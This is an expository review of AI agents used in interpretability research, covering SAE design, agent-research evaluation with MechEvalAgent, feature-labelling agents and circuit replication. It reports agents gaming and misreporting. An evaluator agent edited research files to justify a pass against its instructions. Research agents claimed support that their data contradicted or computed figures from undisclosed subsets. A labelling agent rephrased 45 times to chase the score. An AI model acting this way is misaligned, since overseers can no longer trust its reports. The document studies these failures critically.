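An agent's optimism does less harm when a program, rather than the agent, computes the score. David Chanin set up such a case in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026). The task was to design a better SAE for a synthetic benchmark that *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had introduced shortly before.

The benchmark involves no language model. A program decides which of 16,384 invented features are active, multiplies each one's direction by a strength, and adds up the results to make an activation of 768 numbers. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Because the program knows the true features, it can score an SAE exactly. Each SAE feature is paired with the true feature whose direction is closest, and the F1 score measures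 how well their activations agree:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the true feature's activations on which the SAE feature is also active. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 100 samples, 90 of them correctly, and the true feature is active on 120. Then P = 0.90, R = 0.75 and F1 = 0.82. The benchmark averages F1 over all SAE features.

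The best existing design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored 0.88. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the true answers, scored 0.97, which Chanin treated as the ceiling.

Chanin ran Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop in Claude Code, giving it the same short instruction each time to follow the task file. In each round Claude proposed a change, wrote the code, trained an SAE and wrote a report. Training took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Chanin sometimes edited the list of ideas in the task file. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day. The average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced these gains.

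| Change | What it does | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Falling limit on active features | Allows more active features early in training than at the end | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Detached levels | Stops the middle-sized dictionaries from influencing the smaller ones during training | An option in Chanin's code, which he suggested |
| LISTA encoder | Uses the reconstruction error to correct the first encoding | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
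| TERM loss | Gives more weight to badly reconstructed samples | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | Moves the most often active features into the smallest dictionary | Chanin |

The LISTA encoder impressed Chanin most, because he hadn't known the 2010 method. In the earlier invented dictionary of "French", "cooking" and "French recipes", the SAE encoded the activation (3, 4) as 4.5 of "French recipes", which rebuilt (2.7, 3.6) and left an error of (0.3, 0.4). The LISTA encoder multiplies this error by the encoder matrix, which gives 0.5 for "French recipes". It then adds 0.3 times that result to the original value, giving 4.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.65. If the SAE keeps only the largest value, it now rebuilds (2.79, 3.72), and the squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.12.

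Claude was working on a better SAE, which may help someone explain a model later, but Claude didn't explain one in this experiment. The task also suited an agent unusually well, because it had one metric to raise and gave a result every 20 minutes.

The score did not prevent every false conclusion. In one round, a bug kept the code for a new idea from running, and Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also tended to keep refining its first successes, and Chanin had to push it towards different ideas.

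The larger doubt is whether the gains carry over to real models. Claude developed and scored its changes on the same synthetic model, and Chanin suspects that some of them overfit it. A commenter on the post warned that agents can try far more ideas than people, so some apparent gains will be luck unless researchers confirm them on separate data. Another commenter's Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same benchmark by a different method. On SAEs for language models, the LISTA encoder seemed to fail at the setting that worked best on synthetic data, and at weaker settings Chanin couldn't separate its effect from noise. Existing tests on language models are so noisy that evaluating one change properly can cost more than $1,000 in computing.

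### Agents that check the research

Circuit analysis usually has no score like F1, so someone has to read the agent's report and decide whether to believe it. Chenhao Tan argued that reviewing and trusting agents, rather than getting them to run experiments, had become the bottleneck in 2025. In one example from his group's work, an agent claimed to have validated a circuit for a task like indirect object identification, but its code only checked whether each component was on the list of allowed components. Other reports described ablation studies that the code did not contain, or called a test causal when it was not.

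Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper that Chenhao Tan co-wrote, built a system called MechEvalAgent to catch such errors. It runs on Claude Code and uses Scribe for its notebooks. Separate agents take a research project through these steps:

1. One agent compares the plan, code, results and report. It checks that the code carries out every step of the plan, that the conclusions match the recorded results, that the effects are not trivially small, that the report justifies its main choices, and that it gives error bars or statistical tests.
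2. If an agent did the research, the evaluator also checks whether it pursued the goal and method in its instructions.
3. Another agent runs the code block by block. It checks that each block works, computes what it should, doesn't repeat another block and serves the project's goal.
4. A fresh agent repeats the experiments from the plan, the code and a written guide to the code. It cannot see the original report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. A different agent then compares the two sets of results, which have to agree within 5%, and the two sets of conclusions.
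5. The last agent tests whether the finding holds for another model and for new data. It has up to three attempts to find a suitable case, and one success is enough. If the project proposes a method, the agent also tries it on a similar task.

Each check either passes or fails. Bai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs.

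They tried it on 30 projects. In ten replications, an agent built on Scribe re-investigated known results, such as the indirect object circuit. In another ten, the same kind of agent studied open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers. A human expert also went through the same checklist for each project, including rerunning the code.

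| | Agent replications | Agent work on open questions | Published human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the expert | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Expert's average time per project | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

The agents' research passed nearly as many checks as the published human work. More than 90% of the agent projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is less serious than it sounds, because a single broken block of code counts as a failure and the research agents often fixed such errors in the next block. Missing statistics were a more serious problem. None of the 20 agent projects reported adequate error bars or significance tests, while 60% of the human projects did.

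Some conclusions contradicted the agent's own data. In the indirect object replication, the agent measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name its circuit reproduced. A good circuit would score near 100%. This one scored −4.2%, but the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent was repeating what its underlying language model had learned about this famous circuit in training. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random parts.

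MechEvalAgent found other problems only by running the code. In a replication about acronyms, the research agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the repeated experiment gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure from the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human expert had not noticed. The higher score favours the circuit, but the reported one still did not match the described method.

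MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified and 51 they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human one. To measure the value of running code, Bai and colleagues also tested one evaluator that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. These agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, partly because they failed too many projects, since an evaluator that cannot run code has little basis for concluding that it works.

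The figure of 51 extra problems needs some caution because a failure in any one of three runs was enough to count, and some of the disagreements were about standards. For instance, MechEvalAgent marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts accepted them, and it agreed with them on only 30–40% of those judgements. The experts rated its reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project.

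MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was looking for. In early runs it sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass, against its instructions. It sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favour. Stricter instructions and file restrictions nearly eliminated the editing. Bai and colleagues used Claude Code for every evaluation and suggest that future systems combine different models. Chenhao Tan had already said in his talk that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such an evaluator.

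The checks on whether a finding generalises were the weakest. MechEvalAgent could pass a finding because early layers played a similar role in another model, a similarity the experts considered too superficial. Rerunning an experiment also cannot reveal an error that the rerun repeats, such as underestimating the importance of an attention head that has a backup.

### The agent in the Oxford agenda

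*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026), a research agenda published at Oxford in January, proposes that explanations also be tested by whether they help someone find and fix errors in the model. In the agenda's main example, a doctor asks why a medical model advised against surgery. An agent turns the question into hypotheses, such as that the model used the patient's age directly or that age activated a more general representation of risk. It then compares the model's responses to young patients with many risk factors and elderly patients with few. It locates the parts of the model responsible and explains them in medical terms. If the doctor says that age counted for too much, the agent chooses an editing method and permanently changes the model's weights.

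Barez argues that if an edit based on the agent's explanation fixes the problem, the agent had found the right parts. That is too strong, because an edit, like steering, can work through a part the model doesn't normally rely on. One version of the proposed check is also circular. A second language model, the "investigator", reads the target model's activations and answers questions about them. The agent edits the target model until the investigator answers that, say, hair colour no longer influences the decision, then asks the investigator again to confirm the fix. The edit might change only what the investigator detects. Barez also proposes independent checks, including tests on varied patients, on unrelated abilities and on stand-ins for the removed factor, such as date of birth instead of age.

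Many of the parts already existed in January 2026, including SAEs, transcoders and methods for tracing circuits. Researchers also had LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and editing methods such as ROME, which changes stored facts, and PISCES, which removes concepts from the weights. Barez had not built the agent that would choose among these tools, learn from the results and connect them to an expert's corrections. Barez calls the agenda "not a finished system" and reports no experiments. Some of the proposed tests use models with planted backdoors, for which other researchers have built separate auditing agents. Another test needs a collection of deliberately biased models that nobody had yet made.

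## From November 2025: agents that explain one feature at a time

The agent that Barez described in January 2026 was still a proposal, but researchers had already built agents for the smaller job of working out what a single feature responds to. Han and colleagues released one of them, SAGE (SAE Agentic Explainer), in November 2025 and presented it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

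### SAGE tests several hypotheses at once

SAGE divides the work among four roles. GPT-5 plays all four, with different instructions for each. A feature goes through these steps:

1. The *Explainer* reads the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly, which come from Neuronpedia, and writes four hypotheses. Its instructions ask for claims specific enough to test, such as that the feature detects Python import statements rather than "programming". At least one hypothesis has to be a negative control, about text that should not activate the feature.
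2. The *Designer* writes a test sentence for each hypothesis.
3. The harness runs each sentence through the target model and its SAE and records the feature's activation. The *Analyzer* compares the result with the prediction and decides what happens to the hypothesis.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis or reached its limit on turns. The *Reviewer* then checks whether each hypothesis has had at least two or three tests, and can ask for more. After at most three such reviews, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

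The Analyzer chooses among four transitions:

| Test result | Transition | What SAGE does next |
|---|---|---|
| Strong activation, as predicted | Accept | Keeps the hypothesis for the final explanation |
| Repeated tests with little activation | Reject | Drops the hypothesis |
| Partial match | Refine | Rewrites the hypothesis and the test sentence |
| Activation that contradicts the prediction | Refute | Keeps the hypothesis and tries a different sentence |

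The name "Refute" is misleading, since the hypothesis survives. The step exists because one sentence can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, such as an unusual spelling that changes how the key word splits into tokens.

Several hypotheses can pass SAGE's tests, so it can describe a polysemantic feature without combining its meanings into one phrase. It reported that one feature in Qwen3-4B responds to the ordinary noun "amnesty" and to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to lookalikes such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster".

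The "can't" detector described earlier, from a Qwen3-4B transcoder for layer 23, shows why the choice of test sentence matters. If every top passage contains "can't", the passages fit Neuronpedia's broad label and the narrower one equally well. A test sentence with "can't" won't separate the two labels either, because both predict an activation. Separating them requires a test sentence with a different contraction.

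In SAGE's run, Test 2 used "won't" and the activation was zero. Under the rules above, SAGE tries again after one such result instead of rejecting the hypothesis. Test 10 used "don't" and also gave zero, which left the narrower hypothesis. The final explanation adds that spelling variants, punctuation and line breaks make no difference, and that the activations are moderate and sometimes spill over.

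SAGE ran similar tests to find the limits of what activates a Gemma 2 2B feature for locks in multithreaded code. The feature responded to locking code in Python, C++ and Java but stayed inactive on "He turned the lock on the door."

### Generative and predictive accuracy

Han and colleagues score explanations in two ways. *Generative accuracy* measures whether an explanation can be used to write text that activates the feature. A language model reads only the explanation and writes several sentences. A sentence succeeds if the feature's highest activation on it is more than half its maximum across the ten starting passages. For example, if that maximum is 20 and the feature's activation exceeds 10 on six of ten sentences, the score is 0.6.

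*Predictive accuracy* is a version of OpenAI's simulation score. It is the correlation between a simulator's predicted activations and the real ones on new passages from the high, medium and low parts of the feature's range. For each token, the simulator predicts the average of the levels from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability it gives each. If it gives level 0 a probability of 80% and level 5 a probability of 20%, it predicts 1.

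The table shows results for four layers of each target model. The first number in each pair is for a one-shot label from Neuronpedia's method, and the second is for SAGE. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top passages.

| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B, generative | GPT-OSS-20B, predictive | Qwen3-4B, generative | Qwen3-4B, predictive | Gemma 2 2B, generative | Gemma 2 2B, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
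| 3 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.68 / 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.57 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.12 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.67 |

SAGE's generative accuracy was higher in all twelve comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Its predictive accuracy was clearly higher on GPT-OSS-20B but barely different on Qwen3-4B, where the two methods tied at layer 11. Each number is an average over only ten features, so a change of 0.3 in one feature's correlation would move a layer's average by 0.03, which is at least as large as several of the predictive gaps.

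At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, SAGE tripled the baseline's generative accuracy, but nearly three quarters of the sentences written from its explanations still failed to activate the feature strongly.

It is also unclear how many hypotheses SAGE started with in these runs. Han and colleagues say four in their setup, but they describe ten as the default in a separate test of 5, 10 and 15 hypotheses. The number seems to matter little, since predictive accuracy in that test was 0.648, 0.664 and 0.667 respectively.

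### Does the loop train for the test?

Generative accuracy is measured in much the same way that SAGE tests its hypotheses. In SAGE's loop, GPT-5 writes a sentence to fit a hypothesis, and SAGE accepts the hypothesis if the sentence activates the feature. The harness computes generative accuracy by having a language model write sentences to fit the final explanation and checking whether they activate the feature. SAGE's explanations have therefore passed a similar test before they are scored, while the one-shot labels have not been tested this way. SAGE's gains are much smaller on predictive accuracy, which the loop doesn't compute.

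The gain in generative accuracy is still real, because the sentences are new and the activations are measured in the target model rather than judged by another model. But the score can detect only some errors. The earlier invented feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, yet it gets a perfect score because every sentence written from it will activate the feature. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and loses points whenever a sentence mentions a bus stop. Detection with random passages has the opposite weakness, since it penalised the narrow label but didn't detect that the other was too broad.

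One remedy is to test near misses as well. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* had already used inactive sentences that closely resemble activating ones to expose labels that are too broad. In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, combined the two kinds of test in an agent called DAFI. A language model writes sentences that should activate the feature according to the label, and similar ones that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates:

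input score = 2 × A × B / (A + B)

A is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and B is the share of the second group that does not. For the "stop" feature, suppose that half of the near misses for the narrow label contain "won't stop", and that half of the sentences for the broad label use "stop" without a negation:

| Label | A | B | Input score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" (true) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
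| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| the word "stop" (too broad) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

On 100 Gemma Scope features, SAGE scored 78.3% on this measure and DAFI scored 91.4%. This comparison is biased against SAGE in the same way that SAGE's own comparison was biased in its favor. DAFI revises a label for up to ten rounds until A and B both reach 0.8, a target SAGE was not built to meet.

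*SAEExplainer* uses the measurement as a training reward. It trains a language model to write labels and rewards each label by the highest activation that any text written from it produces. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, its labels scored 5 to 7 points higher than Neuronpedia's GPT-5 labels on generative accuracy. On a separate test of whether labels capture the text that activates a feature, the two sets of labels scored about the same on one layer (77.3% and 77.0%), and SAEExplainer's scored slightly lower on the other. On Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer's labels scored higher on both measures.

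A low generative accuracy can also result from the feature rather than its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write ten new texts similar to a feature's activating examples, without using a label, then counted how many activated the feature. Some features whose top examples had a clear, consistent meaning activated on few of the new texts. Even a correct label for such a feature would get a low generative accuracy. In preliminary tests, giving the model an automatic label along with the examples made its texts less likely to activate the feature.

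### NeuronScope splits a neuron's meanings

Single neurons are harder to explain than SAE features because most have several unrelated meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) divides the task among four agents. The Hypothesis Agent reads a neuron's top activating passages and writes long descriptions that keep every plausible cue. The Decomposition Agent splits these into single conditions, each a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when". The Clustering Agent groups similar conditions and keeps the most typical one from each group. The Refinement Agent then rewrites each of these separately, for up to five rounds of eight candidates, and keeps the version that lets a simulator best predict the neuron's activations.

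Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B is an example. The Hypothesis Agent produced three descriptions of it: calculation, the start of comments and code blocks, and faulty code. The Decomposition Agent turned these into 16 conditions, which clustering reduced to six. The final list includes the "#" that begins a Python comment, the "+" that marks an added line in a record of code changes, and unfinished code. Two of the six are about the start of comments, so the list overstates how many meanings the neuron has. It also leaves out calculation, the first description.

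NeuronScope's Refinement Agent raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 at layer 5 of Llama. This compares the same system with and without refinement, so it does not show that splitting gives better labels than a one-shot method. NeuronScope is only partly an interpretability agent, because its agents rewrite descriptions and check them against activations on existing text but, unlike SAGE, do not design new inputs to test a hypothesis.

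### Parkhamchuk and Payne: a tool for each failure

Parkhamchuk and Payne began by looking at how one-shot labels fail. They worked in SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, and studied an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They judged Delphi's labels for the first 50 features by five criteria. A label should cover most of the feature's activations, take one or two short sentences, hold up against edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. By this standard, 19 of the 50 labels failed.

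They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, with tools chosen to match the failures:

| Failure | Labels | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Lists of tokens instead of the general pattern | Hypothesis tests, examples from the whole range of activation strengths, similar passages that don't activate the feature |
| Output-centric feature described by its input | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications | List of promoted tokens, steering |
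| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that detects tokens ending in "u" | Scoring a draft label during the run, then revising it |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where a person needed 14 | Notes saved during the run |

The hypothesis test was the most useful. The agent can write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, pairs that differ only in the element under test, or sentences meant to disprove the current hypothesis. For one feature whose examples mentioned video, the agent wrote sentences about music videos. They didn't activate the feature, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

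An investigation used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens of text, and the agent often found something important early on and then left it out of the final label. To address this, Parkhamchuk and Payne added one tool that saves an observation as a note and another that retrieves all the notes before the agent writes its answer. This consistently improved the labels, but in several runs the agent still reached a correct explanation partway through, kept refining it and ended with a worse one.

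The agent did better on some features where Delphi had failed. Delphi linked one feature to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. In another feature, the agent found a pattern of paragraph breaks that Delphi had missed.

### Why careful human labels scored worst

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked human interpretability experts to label features, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. They compared all three methods on 27 features with Delphi's detection and fuzzing scores and a third score based on text embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

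| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Delphi and the agent each had the best label for 13 features, and the experts had the best label for one. The experts fell behind almost entirely on detection and fuzzing, in which a language model applies the label to passages. They were less than two points behind on the embedding score.

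The experts wrote labels to meet the five criteria, which meant covering weak activations. More than 98% of a feature's activations fall below the top range and look much noisier than the top examples. A label that accounts for them needs qualifications, which Parkhamchuk and Payne think confuse the scorer. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%.

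The most likely explanation for that result is that the scorer was confused. Every passage containing "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied them perfectly would catch at least as many activating passages with the expert's label as with the other. The expert's label would score lower only if many inactive passages contained "thus far" or "to date", which is unlikely in random text.

Labels for output-centric features lose points for another reason, since detection tests only which passages activate a feature. An expert labeled one such feature as anticipating a next token related to applications. The scorer may have been working correctly when it gave this label 55% and Delphi's description of the input 85.5%.

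### Why the agent neglected steering

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are output-centric, and all the automatic methods gave wrong explanations for them. The agent had a steering tool for these cases. It searched for a steering strength that changed the output without ruining it, usually around 2 to 3, since higher values produced gibberish. The agent rarely used the tool, because steering evidence doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores.

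The agent was just as quick to pursue higher scores when it could get them. On a feature involving grammatical words, it ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its label 45 times in a row for a gain of 2%, without investigating further. The final label scored 73.1% on the embedding measure. A 2% gain can easily be luck. If the score were based on 200 passages, its standard error would be about 3 points, and picking the best of 45 wordings favours whichever one happens to suit those passages.

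The agent's labels became more like Delphi's as Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, and its scores correlated with Delphi's at 0.81 across features. They concluded that every approach they tried gamed the score rather than producing better explanations.

If the score causes the neglect, changing the score should help. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) had already proposed judging labels by both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the output, and found that combined methods did best on both. DAFI builds both tests into its loop. It amplifies the feature in text that activates it, measures which next tokens become more or less likely, and writes a separate output label. The output score rises when the label covers promoted tokens and falls when it includes suppressed ones. Across 250 features, revision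 raised the average output score from 32.5% to 69.5%.

DAFI also suggests that labeling only a feature's input leaves out more than the 15% figure implies. Among 215 features with good labels for both input and output, the two labels had different meanings for 70.7%. Most of these differing labels were still related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Others had no clear link, such as a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst". A language model and the authors sorted these cases, and two annotators doing a similar exercise on 40 features agreed on only 70%, so the proportions are rough.

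### The features or the scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue, with some caution, that the features themselves limit the scores. An SAE can split one concept into several narrow features. It can also leave gaps in a general feature, so that a feature for dogs stays inactive on "golden retriever" because a more specific feature has taken over that case. No short label describes such a feature well, and every method will do poorly on it. As evidence, they grouped the 27 features by how much of the total activation comes from the single most common token. Scores fell as the activation spread over more tokens:

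| Share of activation from the most common token | Features | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 20–50% | 12 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 10–20% | 5 | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Less than 10% | 5 | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

But a faulty scorer would produce the same drop in scores, because features with scattered patterns need more complicated labels, which the scorer seems to apply badly. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* describes the general problem that a score based on a written explanation reflects the quality of the explanation and the scoring as well as the quality of the feature.

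Two results suggest that the features themselves weren't what limited the scores. The experts scored about 20 points below Delphi even on the five features dominated by one token, where messy features can't explain the gap. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies on each feature and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Some of its gain may come from choosing labels by the same score used to evaluate them, but scores above 84% were evidently possible.

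Later work raises further doubts about scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices made in the labelling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores, which makes the two-point gap between Delphi and the agent hard to interpret. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a simple rule, which ignores the label and uses only clues in how the test passages were put together, beat language-model scorers on every fuzzing dataset measured. The paper's recommended fixes include cutting passages at random points and choosing the marked tokens in inactive passages the same way as in active ones.

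The scorer is therefore the better explanation for the experts' low scores, although the features may still explain part of the decline for scattered patterns. Researchers could test this by giving the same labels to people or to a stronger scorer than Haiku, which both wrote and scored the labels here. If the experts' labels then scored well, the original scorer was the problem. Some uncertainty would remain, because the experts wrote their labels to meet the authors' criteria, and the authors also judged those labels better than Delphi's.

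### The cost of a whole layer

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne chose a fixed set of tools over a notebook partly to keep costs down. For an SAE with 16,384 features, one layer would cost:

16,384 × $0.39 ≈ $6,400

16,384 × $1.70 ≈ $27,900

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so labelling one such SAE per layer would cost about $166,000 to $724,000. By comparison, detection scoring for one layer costs about $97 at Paulo and colleagues' price of $590 per 100,000 features.

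Other agents use at least as many tokens as DAFI. In DAFI's tests, SAGE used about 796,000 tokens per feature and DAFI about 758,000, or roughly 13 billion and 12 billion for a layer. Claude Code used 13.3 million tokens per feature with no budget limit. Its input score was 94.0%, slightly higher than DAFI's, and its output score was 54.8%, compared with 66.7% for DAFI, although Claude Code was tested on only 25 features.

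Running the agent only where a one-shot label fails would be cheaper. If Delphi's 38% failure rate held for the whole layer, the agent would run on about 6,200 features and cost $2,400 to $10,600. The difficulty is finding those features. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the failures by reading the labels, and a low detection score would not have caught all of them. For example, Delphi's failed label for the "applications" feature scored 85.5%.

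## March 2026: an agent repeats published circuit analyses, and its authors question the result

SAGE, DAFI, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent explain single features. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues instead gave an agent lists of the components in circuits that people had already located, and asked it to work out what each component does. They compared its answers with explanations that researchers had already published. The agent did fairly well, but most of their paper is about why that result means less than it seems to.

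### The human account of the indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to map the best-known of these circuits, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 Small favours the right name over the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The paper measures this preference by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's and averages 3.56.

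One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. To find out whether GPT-2 Small does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked for heads that directly affect the scores of the two names, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's influence along one route without changing the others. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero, and the "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

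| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which gives the same signal by another route |
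| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", read the signal from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads | Take over if the name movers stop working |

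Wang and colleagues reported gaps in this account. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. They also didn't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

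### How the agent works

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and studies one component at a time. It starts with 20 example prompts, the token position to examine, and the logit lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. It can then use the four tools described earlier.

In each round, Claude interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and lists new experiments with a purpose for each. The run ends when Claude submits a final hypothesis instead of more experiments. Claude's instructions require it to use patching, because the other tools give only correlational evidence.

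The instructions also explain how patching can show whether an activation carries an identity or a position. For example, one prompt might be "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is", and a second might begin with Austria and Vienna in place of France and Paris. The agent replaces the activation at "Italy" in the first prompt with the one at "Austria" in the second. If "Vienna" becomes more likely, the activation carries the country's identity. If "Paris" becomes more likely, it carries something like "the first country mentioned", which is France in the first prompt. The distinction matters for the indirect object circuit, where Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that position has the larger effect.

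Once every component has a description, Claude groups the components that have the same function and describes each group. It does this separately for each token position and runs no new experiments.

### One round on head 9.9

Haklay and colleagues print part of a run on head 9.9, one of the name movers. In the starting results, the head attended mostly from the final "to" to the name of the person who was not giving anything, with a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver and 0.87 on "Ryan" when Kenneth was. Under the logit lens, the head's output promoted the same name, often with a probability above 0.9.

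Claude proposed five hypotheses about what the head looks for:

1. the recipient, after a verb of giving
2. whoever is not acting, whatever the verb
3. the first person in a phrase like "X and Y", if that person is not the subject
4. a name at a certain place early in the prompt
5. a combination of a giving verb and a phrase ending in "to"

Claude then designed experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses. Sentences with other verbs, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", would test the first two, and sentences with the names in a different order would test the third and fourth. Claude also wrote prompts with three people, and planned to patch in the head's activation from a prompt where it attends to someone else.

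The design has a small flaw. Claude asked for the attention pattern at position 10 in all three sentences with new verbs, but the sentence about Sarah is a word longer than "Robert and Lisa entered the room. Robert looked at", so position 10 is probably not the last word in both. The helper that lists token positions is meant to prevent this mistake, but Claude has to choose to use it.

In its final hypothesis, Claude described a mechanism for "human recipient identification". After an action verb and "to", the head attends to the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. Replacing the head's activation lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. The head did not do this for non-people, such as companies.

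This fits the published description of a name mover, but some of the details are doubtful. Claude concluded that the head carries structural information rather than a particular name, because patching did not transfer names between prompts. But the logit lens had shown the head's output pointing to one specific name, and Wang and colleagues found that name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Patching a single head probably failed to change the answer because the other name movers were still writing the original name. Claude also said that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", though none of its experiments tested this.

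### Six tasks and three measures

Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits with published descriptions and groupings. They left the eight backup heads out of GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit.

| Task | Target model | What the model has to do | Components | Human groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | Name the recipient | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | Name the recipient | 14 heads | 7 |
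| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Continue "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" with "O" | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 Medium | Give the colour of one object in a list | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | Say which item is in a given box | 64 heads | 4 |

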